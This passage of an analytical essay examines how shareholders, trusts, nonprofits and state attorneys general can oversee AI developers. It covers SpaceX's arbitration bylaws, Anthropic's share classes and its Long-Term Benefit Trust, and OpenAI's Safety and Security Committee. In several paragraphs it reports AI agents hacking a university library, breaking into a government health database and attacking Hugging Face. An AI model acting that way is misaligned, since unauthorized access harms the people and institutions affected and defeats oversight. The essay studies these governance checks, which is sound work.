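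People who don't own shares can ask a court for more than shareholders can. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents trying to hack a university's digital library and gaining unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. A court may well refuse such a sweeping request, but the nonprofits can base their case on danger to the public and don't have to show that either incident lowered anyone's stock price.

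People directly harmed by a product can also sue for themselves. Women whose images Grok users turned into sexual deepfakes have brought a proposed class action against Musk's AI company, and a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### How SpaceX limits lawsuits

SpaceX's shareholders face much tighter limits than these women. For decades, American regulators discouraged listed companies from forcing shareholders into arbitration, where a private tribunal decides the case instead of a court. A company can't sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect, and the SEC would not speed up that step for a company with a mandatory arbitration clause. A lawyer who drafts arbitration clauses for companies recalls in Consumer Finance Monitor that SEC staff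 made a client remove one about thirty years ago.

The SEC dropped this objection in a September 2025 policy statement. It reasoned that federal arbitration law, as the Supreme Court reads it, generally requires courts to enforce such agreements, and that its own job was to make sure companies disclosed them. It took no position on whether any particular clause was enforceable. SpaceX went public with an arbitration clause nine months later.

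SpaceX's bylaws send nearly every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, which began hearing cases in 2024. But only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main law against securities fraud. A shareholder with such a claim must therefore file in the Texas court, get a final ruling that it can't hear the claim, and only then go to arbitration, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Deminor has a commercial interest because it funds investor lawsuits, but Consumer Finance Monitor describes the same sequence.

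SpaceX's arbitration is unusually similar to a court case. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the tribunal must follow rules of evidence and give reasons, and that a court can review its legal errors. But SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions in every forum, along with jury trials. A class action lets one case cover everyone with the same complaint.

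Most shareholders lose too little to sue alone. Suppose SpaceX lied about Grok's safeguards and its stock fell 10% below the $135 offer price when the truth came out. Someone with 100 shares would lose $1,350, far less than a lawyer would cost. The people who bought the 555.6 million shares in the offering would together lose $7.5 billion, which a class action could pursue in a single case. Under SpaceX's bylaws, if more than three similar claims go to arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait, and the first claim's result doesn't bind the others.

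SpaceX still allows derivative suits, but only by shareholders who own at least 3% of its stock. That was about $53 billion at the offering's valuation of $1.77 trillion, or more than 26,000 times the stake shareholders need to bring a balancing suit at Anthropic. Musk is the person shareholders would be most likely to sue, and the pension officials who wrote to SpaceX in May thought he might be the only person who could meet the threshold.

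Texas allowed this threshold in Senate Bill 29, enacted in 2025. *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* (Chatman, 2026) reports that the law also narrowed rights to inspect records and made the requirements for a complaint stricter. Even a shareholder with 3% would find it hard to win at trial, because Texas protects directors from liability unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law, or acted beyond the company's powers (*Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*). SpaceX has no board committee for AI safety. A similar gap at Boeing helped that company's shareholders, but the same argument would probably be less effective in Texas.

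No court appears to have ruled on SpaceX's bylaws yet. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said someone would certainly challenge them, and that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The ban on class actions looks strongest for claims in arbitration, where federal law supports it, and weaker in the Texas court. The 3% rule has stronger legal support. A federal court had already upheld the Texas law behind it, according to a March 2026 note by the law firm DLA Piper that Deminor cites.

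Anthropic could not easily copy this system because it is a Delaware company. Delaware lets companies choose which court hears their internal disputes, as Morris Nichols' *Forum Selection Provisions* (2024) explains, so Anthropic's charter or bylaws could require shareholders to bring derivative suits in Delaware. They could also send claims about its prospectus to federal court. But Delaware doesn't let companies force internal claims into arbitration, and it tightened its rules on other shareholder claims in 2025. If a Delaware company required arbitration anyway, a judge would have to decide whether federal arbitration law overrides the state's ban.

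### Who gains from these lawsuits?

Companies argue that shareholder suits mostly enrich lawyers. The lawyers often take a percentage of the settlement, so they can profit from a weak case if settling is cheaper for the company than fighting it. In a securities-fraud case, the company or its insurer usually pays, so current shareholders partly compensate other investors, and some investors belong to both groups. Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive, since an honest internal memo about a dangerous model could become evidence.

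Some evidence supports the complaint about weak cases. Grundfest's *The Limits of Delaware Corporate Law* (2019) found that after 2015 plaintiffs began filing many more claims over share offerings in state courts, where judges dismissed fewer cases. Insurance for directors and officers of newly listing companies then became significantly more expensive. Companies responded by adopting clauses that sent these claims to federal court, and Delaware's Supreme Court approved such clauses in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020). This solution was milder than SpaceX's because shareholders could still sue as a group.

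Chatman defends SpaceX differently, arguing that investors should be free to accept a bad bargain if the company tells them about it. But she concedes that index funds may have to buy the stock whatever its terms, so the people whose savings are in those funds never really agreed to them. The pension officials add that private arbitration stops courts from developing the law in public and removes a deterrent to misconduct.

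It is less clear how much deterrence AI companies would lose. Directors seldom pay settlements themselves, and a $237.5 million payment like Boeing's would be less than 0.02% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The changes that shareholders win in a settlement may matter more than the money. Alphabet's 2025 antitrust settlement, for example, committed it to setting up its risk and compliance committee and spending $500 million on compliance over ten years. A committee like that could ask about a model before its release, although an antitrust settlement doesn't require it to.

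## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's public shareholders can sue its directors, but they have almost no say in choosing them. The company's seven co-founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect the whole board between them. Employees can settle one kind of dispute over a director the trust has chosen.

Many descriptions of this arrangement predate the stock market listing on November 19, 2026, and are now partly wrong. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a charter analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, common shareholders still elected two of the seven directors in early October, and investors with voting preferred stock elected a third. Under the charter adopted for the listing, a general shareholder vote fills all three seats, and the founders hold a majority of that vote. The trust elects the other four directors.

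### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divides its stock into five classes, two of which consist of a single share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters; 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
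| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Class F differs from the ten-vote shares at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX because its number of votes isn't fixed. It grows with Class A so that the founders always have 50.1% of the general vote. If Class A has *A* votes, the founders' single share has:

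(0.501 / 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004*A*

With 10 billion Class A shares, for example, Class F would have about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sold another 5 billion Class A shares, Class F's votes would rise to about 15.06 billion. Alphabet's founders could lose their majority if the company issued enough ordinary shares, but Anthropic's founders can't lose theirs that way.

The founders can't lose their majority of the votes by giving away stock either. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Lichtenberg. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and keeping the pledge would reduce that to about 2%. If their shares carried ten votes each, a 2% stake would have less than a quarter of the votes. With Class F shares, the founders would still have 50.1%, and Lichtenberg reports that each founder could give away as much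 as 98% of their equity and keep a say in how that 50.1% is voted.

Founders can keep the votes on stock they donate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares held by two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote, because their shares are Class N. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become voting Class A shares. Class F would gain votes to match, so the sale would dilute the voting power of the other Class A shareholders without affecting the founders' majority.

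Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and carry no votes. The company could use the fund to donate to nonprofits or support its mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article. The fund could pay for a great deal of outside safety research, but its value depends on Anthropic's share price, so a charity hoping for a grant might hesitate to call for a costly delay.

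### What happens when the founders disagree or leave?

The seven founders who jointly control Class F are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one won't take a side. If Class A then votes 60–40 in favor, Class F's votes split the same way, and the proposal passes. Outside shareholders could therefore win a general vote if the founders could not agree, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences before the vote.

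As founders leave, control passes to fewer people. Class F lasts until the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If exactly three were left, two would be a majority, and those two could be the Amodei siblings.

Once Class F is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. But they won't be able to replace all three at once, because the board will then split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL. The trust would still elect the other four directors, since Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

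### The trust and its contested seat

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 and gave it control of the board in stages. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. A trustee who loses the support of the other trustees could therefore lose their seat within a year, even if no investor or executive can dismiss them.

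The trust has limited control over one of the four directors. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report, calls this the "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. Zinner's account of the final prospectus also mentions an extra approval requirement for one seat.

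The trust alone decides who fills three board seats and the founders elect another three directors, so the designated director would have the deciding vote in a dispute between them. The employees don't appear to have the right to nominate their own candidate, but they could deny the trust a reliable majority by rejecting its candidate or keeping a director it wants to remove. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

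The founders also have a say in whether to call the employee vote, because Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq allows an executive to sit on this committee, which can challenge the trust's decisions, because Anthropic is a controlled company. According to KSL, Anthropic has that status because of the trust's power over the board.

A vote by employees has some advantages, because they know far more about the company than public shareholders do, and a bad choice by four or five trustees could do a lot of damage. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. But employees work for the executives whose decisions a new director would supervise, and many employees own stock that could fall if a major release were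 delayed.

### Can shareholders abolish the trust?

The charter in force in October had no rule letting the owners of 85% of Anthropic's stock override the trust, though some accounts from before the listing say they could. According to loops, Anthropic could turn Class T into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed.

Shareholders may still be able to end the trust without its consent. loops presumes that a large majority could dissolve it under the trust agreement, a private document that sets out how the trust works. That agreement could contain an 85% rule, but outsiders can't confirm this or rule it out without seeing the terms.

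Even if the rule exists, outside shareholders would find it hard to use now that the founders have Class F. If it requires 85% of the general vote, outsiders can't reach that without the founders, who have 50.1%. The founders could reach it with the support of about 70% of Class A. If it requires 85% of Class A alone, the founders' own shares in that class would make up most of the 15% needed to block its use.

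Given these numbers, public shareholders can no longer win a general vote that the founders oppose. This weakens a warning from before the listing. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law that investors could override the company's mission. If shareholders have a way to end the trust, the founders are now best placed to use it or to stop others from using it.

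Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the trust's structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. That protects the trust from a sudden takeover but would also make a mistake in its design hard to correct.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that Class T disappears or passes to someone who isn't bound by the company's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That is much weaker protection than the trust, because the law gives directors so much freedom in how they meet that duty.

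### What if the trustees think a model is unsafe?

Suppose Anthropic's management plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday, the trustees read the test results and decide that the model is too dangerous, which leaves them four days to stop the release.

The trustees might not have seen the results at all. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises them regular briefings, but a briefing can come after the important decision. The October charter also required advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. Selling access to Claude might not count as a transfer, because customers never receive a copy of the model.

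Using a model inside the company might not count either. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A disagreement about safety could therefore begin months before anyone proposed releasing the model.

The trustees would first check why management believes the release is acceptable. If management argues partly that the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models, the trustees have a veto, because on GovAI's reading of the policy, the risk report then requires their approval.

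If management instead argues that its safeguards are good enough, the trustees have no obvious veto. They can ask for outside reviewers to examine the risk report, but a review could easily take longer than four days. Under Anthropic's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz says the trust can block important decisions. For an ordinary release, it would most plausibly do so through the directors it elects.

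The trustees would therefore call those directors. The board can order management to hold the model back, and it can replace the chief executive if he refuses. It could probably meet online within a day. But the directors owe their duties to the company and don't have to do what the trustees want. They could honestly conclude from the same test results that the model is safe enough.

If the three directors elected by the founders all support the release, the result depends on the trust's four:

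| What the trust's directors do | Votes for release | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree with the trustees | 3 | 4 |
| One sides with management | 4 | 3 |
| All agree with the trustees, but one seat is empty | 3 | 3 |

Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in late October. Under the October charter, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies after the listing and the seat is still empty, Dario Amodei could approve the release by breaking a tie.

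If one director sides with management, the trustees could try to remove that person. Delaware law generally lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The trust is the only holder of Class T, so it might be able to remove the director within a day. But without a replacement ready, the removal would only turn a 4–3 defeat into a 3–3 tie. Finding a good replacement by Friday would be difficult, since the trust had left Kreps's seat empty for at least five months.

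Removing the designated director would be harder still. Disagreeing with the trustees about a model is probably not misconduct, so the nominating committee could refuse to approve the removal and call an employee vote. Management could release the model before the vote was decided.

Employees might side with either group. At OpenAI in 2023, most staff backed the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees also have a financial interest in successful releases, although many may have joined because they cared about safety. A warning from the company's safety researchers could strongly influence them. Employees could also refuse to work on the release without waiting for a formal vote.

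The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to settle a dispute over a release directly, because shareholders don't normally vote on releases and only the trust elects and removes its directors. The founders' strength comes from running the company, having three allies on the board and being hard to replace. Trustees who wanted to overrule Dario Amodei would have to consider whether he and some of the other founders might leave.

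Public shareholders could do almost nothing by Friday. They could sell their stock or ask a court for an order under the company's duty to balance profit and public benefit, but they would need to know about the dispute first. Amazon and Google might hear about it sooner through their partnerships with Anthropic. But they have no general votes either, and their contracts don't obviously let them stop a release.

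The prospectus doesn't settle who has the final say in such a dispute. Management could believe the choice was part of its day-to-day work, while directors believed it belonged to the board. If they discovered this disagreement four days before a launch, they would have little time to resolve it.

Even after a defeat on Friday, the trustees could keep looking for new directors and ask the board to pull the model later, since Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own service after releasing it. This would help if the danger grew slowly as more people used the model, but much less if criminals needed only a weekend to cause serious harm.

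### What has the trust done so far?

There is no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director over safety or forced Anthropic to cancel a release. Its clearest achievement is choosing directors. Besides Kreps, it has chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's announcement didn't say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops worked it out by elimination.

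The trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026. Its appointees then held four of the seven board seats until Kreps left in May. The trust had held the right to appoint a majority since February, but as of late October its appointees had been a majority for only those few weeks.

The appointments have given the trust some influence over safety. Narasimhan and Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed for its listing. Having directors it appointed on the committee should at least make it easier for bad test results to reach someone who doesn't owe their seat to the founders.

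The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of Mythos, a model the company withheld from the general public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. This is the known case closest to the dispute imagined above. But management also chose to limit the release, so the episode doesn't show whether the trustees could have stopped management from selling the model widely.

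The 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to interpret. Earlier versions required the board to consult the trust about changes but left the final decision to the board. The revision gave the trustees their role in approving some risk reports and outside reviewers, but it also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up. The trustees may have thought this was a good trade-off, or they may have objected and been overruled.

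### Are the trustees independent and qualified?

Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that people with no financial interest in the company should choose most of its directors. Trustees don't profit when Claude sells well, and an impatient investor can't vote them out. The founders have far more money at stake, but the company's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In this view, the founders keep investors from changing the company's purpose, while the trust checks the founders.

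Whether the trust can do that depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing them was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, who then gained the power to choose their successors. Frazier thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence.

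One trustee's departure gives some support to that concern. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left the trust to become an Anthropic executive, reducing it to three members. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid conflict with its executives, even without owning any stock, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was too friendly to management as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait several years before joining Anthropic would reduce the problem.

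Mowshowitz has a different objection. He thinks that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, and not one for AI safety. Anthropic says it wants trustees with "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees in October covered the last three fields better than the first:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and once helped to lead GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
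- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. His appointment in October was reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

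None of the current trustees is known mainly for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, is known mainly for that work, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

The trustees may not need to be AI researchers, since their main job is to pick directors and they can ask for outside reviews. Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of making decisions in a crisis with incomplete information, and Stubbs could probably follow a technical dispute about test results. But a trustee without safety expertise would depend on others to notice when a reassuring risk report has left out an important test. A specialist who could spot such gaps would be a good choice for the vacant seat.

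The main question is whether the trustees would accept a large loss for the company when the danger was uncertain. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast with the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, discusses what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which removes one reason to give in. But they would still face executives who knew more about the model and could argue that a delay would hand the market to a less careful competitor.

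Anthropic already makes a version of that argument. According to Mowshowitz, its registration statement commits the company to accepting outside evaluators inside the business, but says the rest of its plan for slowing frontier development must apply across the industry. A trustee who wanted Anthropic to stop for a year on its own would therefore be challenging the company's strategy as well as its judgment about one model. Short delays to fix a specific problem are probably much easier to win.

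Outsiders could judge the trust more easily if they could read its rules. In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. The trust agreement should show whether shareholders can dissolve the trust and by what majority, and the voting agreement should show whether anyone else has a say in how the trustees use their one share.

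## Can a nonprofit and two state attorneys general hold OpenAI to its mission?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has the role at OpenAI that the trust has at Anthropic. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. Outsiders know more about its powers than about the trust's because the attorneys general of California and Delaware required written promises from OpenAI before allowing its 2025 restructuring.

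A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and also supervises charities. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help usually can't sue it, so the attorney general acts for them. OpenAI set up its nonprofit in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority because the nonprofit holds charitable assets there.

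### What changed in 2025

Until 2025, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business directly and investors could earn only a limited return. Any profit above 100 times an investor's original investment would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business and leave it with charitable projects in fields such as health and education. The two attorneys general objected, and OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

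Under the final deal, the Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI Group's ordinary stock, worth about $130 billion at the time, and separately holds the Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint directors. While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or give other shareholders a vote in electing directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board.

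Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion and held 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring. That is slightly more than the Foundation's stake, but Microsoft can't appoint directors.

Shareholders do have one power over the board. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the votes held by the other shareholders, who own 74% of the stock. Microsoft would have to agree, since the others together had only 47% of the stock.

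The company's board appears to have nine members, so shareholders could remove three a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors couldn't take over OpenAI this way, but they could remove a director or two who kept blocking releases.

### Does a mission-only rule favor caution?

In safety decisions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, so they can't release a risky model to spare shareholders the cost of a delay.

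But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. A director could follow the rule and still vote for a quick release, honestly believing that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors.

Fortune found that the nonprofit changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form. These changes matter less than they seem to, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ties both organisations to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, whatever the nonprofit writes on its tax forms.

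The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles. The Charter makes the unusual promise that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain argues that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in its own certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

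### What the attorneys general obtained

The two states negotiated together and got nearly the same terms. The table below lists the ones that matter most for safety. Its last column mostly follows a September review in which Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 commitments, confirmed that OpenAI had kept five, and presumed that it was keeping another eight.

| Commitment | What the public knew by late 2026 |
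|---|---|
| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards or halt a release | It formally asked for two delays |
| The SSC's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers | Zico Kolter, the chair, sits only on the Foundation's board |
| A second director joins only the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
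| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, for free | No sign of any staff dedicated to oversight |
| Senior company managers meet California's attorney general quarterly, and Foundation directors do so twice a year | Nothing about the meetings |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | No known event that would require notice |
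| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | No report as of September |

The notice period lets an attorney general prepare a lawsuit before a change takes effect, but it doesn't give either state a veto. California can also hire experts to study the change at the Foundation's expense.

The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to notify an attorney general before it releases a model. Quarterly meetings are too infrequent to make up for this, since the whole decision about Astra took less than a month.

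### What can the states do about a broken promise?

California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. If the Foundation took away the SSC's power to halt releases, for example, Attorney General Rob Bonta could ask the court to restore it. Both states said they agreed to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI kept its promises, and both reserved the right to go to court, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary lists a fine for breaking a promise.

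The attorneys general can also enforce the duties that the Foundation's directors owe to its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that a state could step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who were undermining the mission. Delaware could do this as readily as California, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. A breach would be hard to prove, though. If the committee had read the test results and honestly judged the model safe enough, a court would probably leave its decision alone.

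In principle, California could go further and argue that OpenAI obtained the state's consent with false information, since the memorandum expressly relies on what OpenAI told the state. But undoing the restructuring would be very disruptive now that employees and investors hold stock in the new company. I doubt a court would do it over anything short of serious deception.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. He had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and then subpoenaed the company, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports.

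The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

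OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

If Bonta wins, the court's order could cover how OpenAI tests its models internally, which a veto over releases does little to control. But the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary companies. Bonta could probably have brought much the same case against Meta or Anthropic, so the lawsuit is better evidence of a state's general powers than of the value of having a charity in charge.

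The lawsuit names both the company and the Foundation as defendants. The Foundation now has a legal reason to deny that anything went wrong with its oversight, at a time when the public would benefit from a frank account.

The investigation raises doubts about how much California learns from the promised meetings, because the state had regular access to senior managers and still thought it needed a subpoena. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

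### How the committee could stop a release

Suppose Altman has accepted his staff's advice to release a new model in ten days. Under the Preparedness Framework, the release will go ahead unless someone above him steps in.

The SSC could hear about the decision through Kolter, who can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information the company gives its directors. If managers considered a worrying test result too minor for the directors, Kolter wouldn't automatically see it either. He could ask for it, because the memorandum gives the Foundation access to the company's research, models and employees, but he would have to suspect that something was missing.

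The committee could then ask for more data, require a safeguard or halt the release. Under the memorandum, the committee would also have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. That sounds stronger than a veto, because the company would have to get the committee's agreement before acting. A contract between the Foundation and the company sets the terms of that right. OpenAI had to give California a copy but hasn't published it.

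In his testimony in Musk's lawsuit, Kolter mentioned a "final review", which suggests the committee does examine models before release. The framework predates the restructuring and, as Not For Private Gain notes, doesn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment. An employee who relied on the framework alone could believe that Altman's approval was final.

If the company went ahead despite the committee's objection, the Foundation could replace the company's directors or try to enforce the contract in court. California could also sue. But the Foundation's full board would have to vote on replacing the directors, and nine of its 11 members would be voting on their own seats on the company's board. If only Kolter and Christiano supported the committee, they would lose 9–2.

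The same nine people could also weaken the committee over time. The memorandum protects the committee's power to halt releases, but other parts of its authority come from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The board has to notify California before it makes a material change to that authority. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but doesn't say how long he must stay, so the board could presumably replace him with someone more accommodating.

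### Nine people on two boards

OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. The argument has some merit, since directors who sit on both boards know the company's business well, and two rival boards could spend months fighting over every release.

The drawback is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. Transformer adds that they largely defer to Altman. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on directors' separate duties to each organisation, given by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. This seems unlikely to change how anyone votes.

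Some directors also have business interests that could affect their judgment. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the deal, draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit. It reports that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own stock in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. It also reports that Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

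A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works in management, so OpenAI meets the requirement if "independent" only means being outside management.

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though it couldn't keep him out, and Kolter has testified to the two delays. In October 2025, before that testimony, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That was too strong, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the committee has ever stopped something that management badly wanted.

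Christiano's appointment is OpenAI's best answer to its critics. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working to make AI systems do what people intend, and has since tested advanced models for the US government. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it said its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, because the memorandum required a second Foundation-only director by late October and he joined about six weeks before that deadline.

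The critics are right about the timing, but the Foundation could have met the requirement by choosing someone far less demanding. A specialist on the SSC is much more likely than another banker to notice a missing test. He joined on September 9, six days after Astra's release, so he had no part in the decision to release it.

Christiano's appointment limits his work for the government. He is still an adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

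### What counts as a safety decision?

The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right apply only to "safety and security" issues. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that pressed California to intervene, point out that the company's articles of incorporation don't define the phrase. Under California's memorandum, it covers everything the committee does in its official role, which is circular because that role is to oversee safety and security.

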